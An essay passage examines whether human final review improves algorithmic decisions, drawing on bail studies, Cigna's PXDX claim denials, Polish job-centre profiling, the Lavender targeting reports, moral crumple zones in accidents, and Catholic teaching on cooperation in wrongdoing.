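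Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 420 mostly different papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone (0.35). The second gap puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results. Combinations performed better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks, than when they did not.

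Only 171 of the estimate's 1,955 comparisons include the AI working alone, and the experiments vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular office. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe as a sanity test. But people using conventional methods found the same pattern in the earlier analysis, so errors by the agents are unlikely to explain it.

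People may also have performed badly because nobody told them when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that feedback on outcomes could help people judge both their own decisions and the AI's advice. The benefits officer gets almost no such feedback, because she never learns what happened to most of the people she refused and hears about a mistake only if someone appeals.

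### The case for dropping the human

If giving a person the final say makes decisions worse, requiring it harms people. Someone who wants fewer wrongful refusals, missed tumours or needless jailings could conclude that human review should end wherever trials show that it adds errors. This view rejects both the religious demand for human supervision of each case and the religious demand for a ban on delegating decisions to machines.

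The most influential evidence comes from bail decisions. In the cases that Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied, the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again, so a program could attempt the same prediction. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the courts' random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. They also tested different assumptions about defendants whom even lenient judges had jailed.

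The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, and so released dangerous people accused of minor crimes and jailed safe people accused of serious ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulated program could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, and could also have narrowed racial disparities. A model trained only to imitate the judges also outperformed them, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

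These results come from a simulation, and no court released anyone on the program's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a different outcome from a randomized trial of a tool that courts use. A judge saw risk scores for some defendants and not for others. The scores did not improve decisions on cash bail, and replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made them worse. Removing the human is therefore poor advice until one knows which program would take over, because results from an advanced research model don't show how well the much simpler score that a county has bought would perform.

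Some judges assess risk better than others. Rambachan (2024), using the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues, estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occur would improve results, but the benefit of replacing every decision depends on how one weighs the harm of jailing people against the harm of crime. Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that a minority of the judges who override a tool's recommendations do better than the tool. Those judges responded to aggravating circumstances and violence in the case reports, while the weaker ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. The study covered only 62 judges, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that a court could learn whose overrides to trust.

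Overrides can also reflect prejudice. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that Virginia judges' departures from an algorithm's sentencing advice were associated with longer sentences for black defendants. In Allegheny County, staff discretion had reduced racial disparities, so discretion has no fixed effect on such disparities. The Virginia judges also followed the algorithm less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from such studies that judges show little sign of over-reliance, which counts against the claim that anyone who works with a score ends up obeying it. Their conclusion may not extend to benefits officers, who lack judges' security and standing.

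The strongest practical objection to removing the human reviewer is that programs can fail suddenly. Suppose a faulty update makes the welfare program wrong about 600 claims in 1,000. The officer who catches 20 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of correct outputs would then correct 120 decisions and make eight wrong. On ordinary days her review reduces the number of correct decisions by nine per 1,000, so she would improve accuracy overall if there were one such failure day in every thirteen. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish taking over when a system fails from detecting individual errors and from improving on what either the person or the system could do alone. Experiments that compare average accuracy mostly measure the last of these, and could miss the value of having a person who can take over when the system fails.

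If 60 per cent of an office's decisions were wrong, someone who read 30 random files a day would almost certainly notice on the first day, so the office wouldn't need a person to review every file to find out. The city could also have another program check the decisions. Wu and colleagues found that teams of AI models sometimes reduced harmful errors, though the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

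The city could also send the officer only the doubtful files. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which academic experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers. Many tried to check all of them and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The formula supports this preference. If 40 of the program's 50 errors are in 100 borderline files, an officer who reads only those files will correct eight errors and introduce about one. The city ends up with 43 wrong decisions instead of 59, but 900 people receive a refusal that no human has considered.

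### What is owed to the person judged

A religious defender would object to the 900 refusals because, for the reasons that Balestrero and the Catechism give, even a correct output is not a decision. The applicants also had no chance to persuade anyone before the refusals took effect. If that chance is worth anything, an office or a court may accept slightly less accuracy to preserve it.

This reply can justify some loss of accuracy only where a person has really considered the case. It does not support an officer who simply clicks to approve the machine's output, and it gives little support to a cursory review that leads to a few bad overrides.

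It is harder to say how much loss recognition by a human judge can justify. If the bail simulation is even half right, keeping judges in charge means jailing many people who would have returned to court and committed no crime. Being listened to does not make up for a month in jail, and most of those people would probably choose the program. Accuracy is part of what a court owes them. The court also owes accuracy to people outside the courtroom, such as a woman attacked by a man it wrongly released. She receives no recognition from the hearing, and defenders of human judges overlook her if they consider only the person judged.

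The reply is stronger where there is no agreed right answer, as with proportionality in war. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose criminal risk for their review partly because researchers can measure rearrest and failure to appear, whereas the correctness of a legal opinion or the right amount of damages is much harder to establish. A program has no error rate for mercy, and without that rate, e, nobody can calculate whether a judge who shows mercy corrects more decisions than she spoils. The argument for removing her therefore cannot be made. In most sentencing, she must weigh the purpose of the punishment as well as whether the defendant will offend again.

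A legislature might therefore let a program estimate the risk and leave the sentence to a judge. This sort of division did better in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Under the bail law in Kleinberg's data, however, risk was the only question, so the same division would leave the judge with nothing to decide.

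## What workload does to the final decision in insurance, welfare and war

Dividing the work between a judge and a program only helps if the judge has time to do her part. An official who must decide 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, if she takes no breaks. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the 200 cases need more than 33 hours of work, and the office is short by more than three officials.

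She could read some files properly and approve the rest unread. If approving a file unread takes ten seconds, she has time to read 45 and must approve the other 155 without reading them. Suppose the program is wrong about ten of the 200. If she picks her 45 at random, she will probably open two or three of the wrong ones and approve the others unread, however carefully she reads.

The office's rules can make even this much reading unlikely. Many procedures require a written justification only when the reviewer disagrees. If the justification takes 15 minutes to write, disagreeing takes her 25 minutes including the reading, the time allotted for ten cases. If her manager also counts closed cases, each override puts her further behind her colleagues.

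Habit also weakens review, because an officer checking a reliable program rarely finds an error. If she spends ten minutes reading each file and the program is right 95 per cent of the time, she reads for an average of 200 minutes for each error she could find. If the program is right 99 per cent of the time, she reads for more than sixteen hours. Unsurprisingly, people in experiments check a reliable system less closely.

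Workload figures can prove that a ten-minute review did not take place, but not that the case needed one. If a claim depends on a single missing code, a few seconds may be enough. Institutions accused of rubber-stamping will probably say their cases are like this, so assessing the accusation requires looking at what the cases involved.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Over two months of 2022, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At ten minutes a claim, the same refusals would have taken about 156 doctors forty full working days.

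The system, PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. An algorithm flags claims that don't match the list, and company doctors sign the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing fifty refusals took ten seconds. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who developed the system with his team, said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared claims. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months.

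Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds. This rule once protected patients with small claims, apparently by accident. Former executives said that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at it, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay. That protection disappeared once a doctor could sign a refusal in a second. In 2014 the company considered adding to the list a test of the nervous system that it had been paying for without looking at the files. ProPublica found a presentation estimating that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna went on to add the test.

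This is good evidence for one part of the fig-leaf charge, because signatures that took little effort made large-scale refusal practical. But Green argued that oversight reassures the public, and the public hadn't heard of this system. The reassurance that mattered here was legal. A former official who helped conceive PXDX said his colleagues thought it might fall into a grey zone, and the company's lawyers told them it was fine.

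Muney argues that the system merely identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each by hand would add to the cost of medicine. He may be right about some claims, but his defence is harder to accept in the case of Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician whose doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary, although the result confirmed the deficiency. On appeal, a second company doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though he could hardly have had one documented without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the blood test, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One case can't establish an error rate, but this claim needed individual consideration.

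Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays but do not deny anyone care. Its later court filing called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were rubber-stamping denials would find it difficult to comply with state law, but it did not say that Cigna's doctors were doing so.

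### The lawsuit in California

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. California law lets only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its PXDX system allows company doctors to review claims and approve or deny them.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California wrote that, if the patients' allegations against Cigna are true, the algorithm refuses the claims, and doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each cannot even provide oversight for it. He used no theology, but reached much the same view as religious defenders of a human final decision who say that an unread approval is no decision. A judge considering a motion to dismiss has to assume that the allegations are true, however,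 and Cigna disputes them. The ruling therefore shows how a court might treat a 1.2-second review, but does not establish that Cigna's doctors worked that way.

The same ruling shows how hard it can be for patients to prove how their claims were handled. Three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, had never gone through PXDX. A Cigna medical officer stated that the system always generates a separate letter, and there were no such letters for these three. The judge dismissed their claims about the algorithm because they had no evidence to the contrary, but they could still sue over the refused benefits. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that insurers in several such lawsuits have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be difficult.

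By August 2026 the case had two named plaintiffs, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The lawyers were still questioning witnesses, whom they shared with a parallel class action in Connecticut. The trial was set for 30 November 2027, more than five and a half years after the refusals ProPublica counted.

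### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

Polish job centres used a profiling program from 2014 to 2019. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers on a computer, which combined them with other data and assigned one of three profiles. The clerk had to choose each answer from a fixed list, even though the questions sounded open. For example, a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 permitted answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. HIIG reports that 2 per cent of the unemployed received the first profile, 65 per cent the second and 33 per cent the third.

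People given the third profile could not join most training and job programmes and had no right of appeal, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be given this profile, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

Job centre clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they altered fewer than one result in a hundred. This figure became a standard example of people deferring to a machine. Yet AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

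If staff disliked the program and still followed it, excessive trust is a poor explanation. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) use interviews, documents and statistics to trace the clerks' reluctance to overrule the program to policy and to how the offices worked, including electronic surveillance, managers and working conditions. Sztandar-Sztanderska, in *How Context Matters*, argues more generally that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the circumstances in which caseworkers supervise a system. If she is right, a course on automation bias would have done little for the Polish clerks, who were already critical of the program.

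They also found that clerks worked around the program without openly correcting it. For instance, a clerk who thought a single mother needed training could have chosen the permitted answer that kept her out of the third profile. The program would then have produced the result the clerk wanted, and the statistics would have recorded agreement. Some clerks counted as following the program may therefore have been making the decision themselves. Such judgment is hard to defend as a safeguard, though, because nobody can review it and it does not help applicants whose clerks are less sympathetic.

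The program ended over data protection, so its end did not settle whether the clerks had exercised judgment. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner complained that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the program could use. The Constitutional Tribunal found, on procedural grounds, that the program breached data protection standards, and a later government withdrew it.

### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

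The best-known wartime allegation concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly identified suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The officers said the army had checked a sample, found it about 90 per cent accurate, and then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

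On those figures, reviewing all 37,000 people would have taken about 206 hours. What the check covers is a bigger problem than how short it is. Confirming that a target is male catches a woman marked by mistake, but not a male relative or neighbour of a militant. If most of the program's errors concerned men, the check would miss most of them even if the officer spent an hour on it.

The Israeli army denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. In both accounts, computers helped officers select targets, but the accounts differ over whether anyone examined the evidence. The 20-second figure and the error rate come from unnamed officers who spoke to one journalist, and outsiders can't check them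 against the army's records.

A quick final step can also follow a great deal of earlier work. A commander might reasonably approve a strike in 20 seconds if an analyst had studied the man for three weeks, so the total time people spent on the case matters. In Muney's account of PXDX, nobody had looked at the claim before the doctor signed, whereas the Polish clerks had at least interviewed the person. The officers who spoke to Abraham described very little human work before theirs, the part of their account that the army's reply most directly contradicts.

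The same applies to the 2026 war with Iran. A statement that a person approved every target would establish who had authority, but not whether that person examined anything. To judge that, outsiders would need the number of targets that software proposed, the number that officers refused, and the time they had for each. These numbers matter even more under the revised American doctrine that Albert describes. An average time would not be enough, since an army could take days over a planned strike on a headquarters and seconds over a missile launcher about to move.

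### What an override rate can show

A low override rate can come from a good program with careful reviewers as well as from rubber-stamping, though critics often treat it as proof of rubber-stamping, as many did with the Polish figure. In the terms used earlier for a program's errors, the share of outputs that reviewers override is e·c + (1 − e)·f, the errors they catch plus the correct outputs they wrongly overturn. An office whose program makes few errors, most of them caught, can therefore have the same override rate as one whose program makes many errors, most of them missed.

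| In 1,000 cases | Program's errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Total overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate program, careful reviewers | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Poor program, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 190 |

Both offices would report an override rate of 1 per cent. A high rate proves just as little, because reviewers who overturned every tenth output at random would look independent but mostly do damage.

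The override rate becomes informative once someone has separately measured how often the program errs. Reviewers can't catch an error without overriding an output, so c, the share of errors they catch, is at most the override rate divided by the error rate, e. If a program is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and staff override 1 per cent, they have caught no more than a tenth of its mistakes. Outsiders could rarely have made this calculation for Poland. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a study of the Polish program by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, points out that restricted access to algorithms often leaves people unable to tell whether the statistical models were applied correctly or used reliable data.

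Appeals offer a rough substitute. The chair of a US House of Representatives committee, in a request to Cigna for documents, noted that patients in the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal programme for older people, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval for treatment. About 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, ProPublica reported. If the appeal decisions were right, at least 16 per cent of all the refusals were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because the 16 per cent excludes wrong refusals that patients didn't appeal. But the 80 per cent success rate can't be assumed for those other refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Nor can these figures be applied to PXDX, which is a separate process.

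It is also not always clear what counts as an error. The Polish program sorted people by their prospects of finding work. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, observes that the jobseekers most likely to stay unemployed are not necessarily the ones a training programme would help most. A caseworker who overrides an accurate prediction might therefore make a better assignment, but an auditor who scored her against the prediction would count it as an error.

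### Records that would tell the two offices apart

An inspector would first want to know how long each file was open, because an average hides how the time was divided. The official with 200 cases averages 2.4 minutes per case whether she skims them all or reads 45 and ignores the rest. Individual times would reveal the difference and show whether she slows down for difficult cases, as people usually do when they are reading. They aren't needed when the average is 1.2 seconds, which is too short to read a file.

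Review times are easy to fake once staff know that managers are watching them, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it. A better test is to mix in files with known errors and count how many the officer catches. The office would have to intercept these files before they affected anybody. It could also give a random sample of real cases to a second officer who hasn't seen the program's output. If the second officer disagrees with the program in 15 per cent of them and the first in 1 per cent, the office should find out why. In Allegheny County, a technical fault accidentally created a test of this kind, and the staff did fairly well.

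Two more records would show the pressures on the reviewer: how many of her overrides a supervisor reversed, and her reasons for agreeing with the program. If she had to write two sentences about the applicant whichever way she decided, disagreeing would no longer take so much more work than agreeing. She might start pasting the same two sentences into every file, but an inspector could spot that quickly.

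In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the state should intervene in a family. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid more attention to very high or low ones. When they departed from a score, they explained that it gave too much weight to past records and particular risk factors and did not account for context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, though they did not object in principle to using one.

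These caseworkers were clearly making decisions. The transcripts show that they discussed the family, whereas an override rate would have shown only that they departed from the scores. They may not have decided well, however. Eiermann and colleagues say that the caseworkers "rationalized" the differences, which suggests that some may have reached their conclusion first and criticised the algorithm afterwards. Discussing each family aloud also takes a team far more than 2.4 minutes, so an insurer could not adopt the practice without issuing far fewer refusals.

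### Changing the reviewer's job

Reducing the caseload is necessary when reviewers don't have time to review each case, but it may not be enough. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they checked an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the workload manageable but boring. One said it felt like a chore, and most complained that they could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

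In the ninth week the researchers changed the job. Tutors could now filter the conversations and choose which to examine, save difficult ones to discuss later, share them with one another, and write directly to a student whom the assistant had misled. They also received comments on their own reviews. The researchers used the tutors' earlier criticisms to rewrite the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

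The review became more substantial. Tutors concentrated on conversations that seemed worth their attention, and some used the new tools to discuss hard cases or correct a problem directly. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the other's rating stayed the same. But they still doubted that their work made a difference, because the assistant's instructions had changed only once. They also wanted clearer guidance about how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another.

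Faas and colleagues describe the results as mixed, and eight participants were too few for a statistical test. They studied how the work felt to the tutors rather than how many errors they caught, so the tutors may have enjoyed the job more without doing it better. The tutors also read the conversations afterwards, when no student was waiting for their approval. A benefits officer can't read only the interesting files if every applicant is owed a decision.

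The tutors' main complaint would still apply to her, even if her list were short enough to read. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for a system in which reviewers never learn what their interventions achieved.

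## Who is blamed when the approved decision is wrong

When a refusal proves wrong and a reporter asks who made it, the letter names the benefits officer but not the manager who set her caseload or the company that wrote the program. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) explains why people tend to blame someone in her position.

Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" and absorb the moral and legal responsibility. The term comes from the part of a car that folds in a collision to absorb force that would otherwise reach the driver. A moral crumple zone, however, protects the technology at the operator's expense. The way a system divides control can be enough to leave the operator with the blame, even if nobody planned it.

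### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the plant's feedwater. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The backup supply failed too, because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. The control room operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

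Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but she points out that they had no direct gauge of the water in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. No indicator showed them the closed valve. Plant managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. All these people had some control over the outcome, but the operators acted last and in the most visible place.

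The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot needed those readings, so the plane passed primary control to the pilots and withdrew the protection that normally prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The wings eventually met the oncoming air at such an extreme angle that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The pilots also couldn't feel through the controls what the other was doing.

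French investigators named a combination of causes, including the feedback from the plane's systems and the crew's training. American news reports led with the pilots. A typical report mentioned farther down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this plane.

Elish traces the habit of blaming pilots partly to two American rules. The first makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives them final authority over its operation. It has required a human final decision in aviation for decades. Under the second, regulators count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which leaves only the pilot to blame for what happens next. Yet research Elish cites shows that pilots pay less attention as automation increases and lose skills they no longer practise,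 so they have to take over when they are least prepared to fly.

### Where the comparison fails

Neither accident shows that the operators were innocent. Elish writes that the Air France pilots had enough information to react, though in many ways the system had left them poorly placed to use it. Calling them a moral crumple zone implies that they received more than their share of the blame, but does not establish how large that share should have been. Her evidence consists mainly of headlines and official reports, and her subject is how people perceive blame, particularly in America. She notes that courts have consistently treated the pilot's final authority as settling who is liable, but she does not examine specific theories of liability.

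Her suggestion that blaming the operator protects the technology is also open to doubt. She notes that Three Mile Island profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry, so blaming the operators can't have spared the industry altogether.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The operators could not tell that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain.

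If she is right, operators are at greatest risk of blame when the public learns of an accident at once and the operators seem to have had a chance to stop it. The welfare office meets only the second condition. Wrongful refusals come to light slowly, which may help the officer, but the override button makes it look as though she could have prevented each one, even if she had no time to use it. An institution that gives a reviewer the formal power to refuse, without the means to use it, makes her easier to blame than if she had no such power.

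### The crashes in Tempe and Key Largo

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Television stations repeatedly showed a video of the driver glancing down before the impact. Elish recounts that the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver.

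Two months after the crash, federal investigators reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car, a modified Volvo, had its own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time but did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Investigators and reporters questioned whether the driver had been watching her phone, so she may well have been careless. But engineers had known for years that people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine they have been watching, and Uber's safety plan depended on her doing so. When Elish published her article, it was the driver who faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

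In 2015 Tesla considered making drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal, which would have been even closer to a required signature. The car would have chosen the moment and done the steering, but a driver who had clicked would have found it hard to say afterwards that the decision wasn't his.

A Florida jury has since assigned part of the blame for a fatal crash to the carmaker as well as the driver. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million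 Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*. It awarded about $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled.

The jury decided that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable driver inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla had argued that it should not answer for what a distracted driver did. By the jury's reasoning, a city would be partly responsible for its officer's failure to read the files, because it gave her too many of them and a program that was usually right.

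The verdict may be overturned or the damages reduced. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July, when the Chamber and its allies asked the court to throw out the verdict. They argue it would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt nonstandard features. Tesla also argues that a pretrial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation. If that share is the $43 million the jury awarded, the cap would reduce punitive damages to about $129 million.

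Even if the verdict stands, it gives operators limited comfort. It came more than six years after the crash, in a civil case, where a jury can divide responsibility into percentages. A criminal court has to decide whether the defendant is guilty and cannot divide guilt in that way. An employer can also discipline a reviewer within a week, before any court has examined the system she was using. The law on defective cars also does not automatically cover a public office that has bought software and overloaded its staff.

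### What overseers feel responsible for

An institution might still hope that people who have to sign will be careful because they know they will answer for the result. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people still feel when software narrows their choices. They asked 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

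Some participants could choose from all six actions. For others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. It never removed the right answer, but in the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People with only one action to choose from felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. The single-action group made the best decisions, presumably because the software had left them only the right action. The other groups were no more accurate with two actions than with six.

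Participants given only one action could still reject it, much as the benefits officer can decline to approve a refusal. They did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, and they didn't feel that the result was theirs. If the officer is like them, she will feel least responsible where the public, seeing her name on the decision, expects her to feel most responsible. That would undermine the hope that having to sign makes her careful.

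Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add a second option just to make people feel responsible. They argue that such "pseudo-choices" shouldn't satisfy legal requirements for oversight. Their experiment used laypeople and a drone that could hurt nobody, and it measured what overseers felt, not whom others would blame. It is also unclear whether the number of actions affected ratings of the AI. The abstract says it did not, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one action and six. The groups did not differ in their ratings of the developer's responsibility.

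### Cooperation in wrongdoing

Catholic moral theology has long had terms for dividing responsibility when several people contribute to a wrong. Formal cooperation means helping a wrongdoer because one shares his aim, as when a bank clerk gives a robber the safe's combination for a share of the money. It is always wrong. Material cooperation means contributing to the act without wanting it, as when a taxi driver who suspects nothing takes the robber to the bank. It can be permissible if the contribution is remote enough and the reason for it is serious enough.

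The benefits officer doesn't want anyone to lose money they are entitled to, so she does not cooperate formally. But her contribution isn't remote, because no refusal takes effect until she approves it. Theologians call taking part in the act itself "immediate" cooperation, and they find it much harder to excuse than the taxi driver's. By this measure, the programmer and the official who signed the contract are both farther from the wrong than she is. Theology seems to rank people by closeness to the act, as the newspapers did in Elish's cases.

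However, in this tradition closeness determines only how strong a reason a helper needs, and the person who orders a wrong is not a helper. The Catechism's list of ways to share in other people's sins includes ordering or advising them, and failing to hinder them when obliged to. A director who balances his budget by relying on wrongful refusals is the principal wrongdoer, however many offices lie between him and the applicant. If he is merely careless about the refusals, he still has a duty to stop them, and more power to do so than she does.

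Fear of losing her job doesn't by itself excuse the officer either. Theologians once debated the case of a servant who, fearing serious harm if he refuses, helps his master climb through a window to rape a woman. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that such a servant commits no mortal sin. Fear can reduce a person's blame, but the gravity of the wrong limits how much it can excuse. The servant's case is far closer to that of a soldier who approves a strike he believes will kill a family than to that of a clerk who approves a doubtful refusal that the city can reverse next month.

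In paragraph 79 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo takes up the broader idea of "structures of sin". The Catechism describes these as the expression and effect of personal sins, and adds that they lead their victims to do evil in turn. The officer fits this description well, because the office wears her down and she then passes the harm on to applicants. In 1987, John Paul II insisted that such structures always go back to concrete acts of individuals, who introduce them and make them difficult to remove. He thus anticipated the objection critics might raise that blaming a structure lets everybody off, since nobody can summon a structure to a hearing. On his view, naming the structure should start a search for the people who built it.

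Those people may not have known what they were building. In paragraph 209 Leo considers researchers who cooperate unknowingly. An engineer who trained a model to rank documents may not have known that a welfare office would use it to refuse claims. Real ignorance excuses her until she learns how the office uses the model. If she then keeps improving it for the same customer, she needs a serious reason, as the officer does.

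In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's adviser on AI, demands that responsibility rest with the developers, companies and governments that create AI systems. They may not use the "black box", meaning a system whose workings even its makers can't fully explain, as an excuse. This answers the complaint that churches leave the blame with the person who makes the final decision. But he also holds that taking a life or depriving someone of liberty must remain a "human burden", which leaves that person with part of the responsibility. He doesn't explain how to divide it between that person and the makers. His list also omits private hospitals and insurers that buy a finished program and overwork their reviewers.

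A secular proposal could fill some of that gap by separating the duty to answer from guilt. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She can't check each message without losing the benefit of the agent, so she sets its rules and limits beforehand, specifies when it must consult her, and inspects the results afterwards. On their account, she is answerable for any harm it does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

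In the welfare office, the officials who chose the program's settings and the caseload had that opportunity. They would owe applicants an explanation even if nobody could prove them negligent. The officer would owe one only for the few precautions open to her. This fits the Catholic view that someone must put right even a blameless wrong. But answerability without fault could also become a formality if an official can satisfy it by reading out a prepared statement.

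### No agent for wrongdoing

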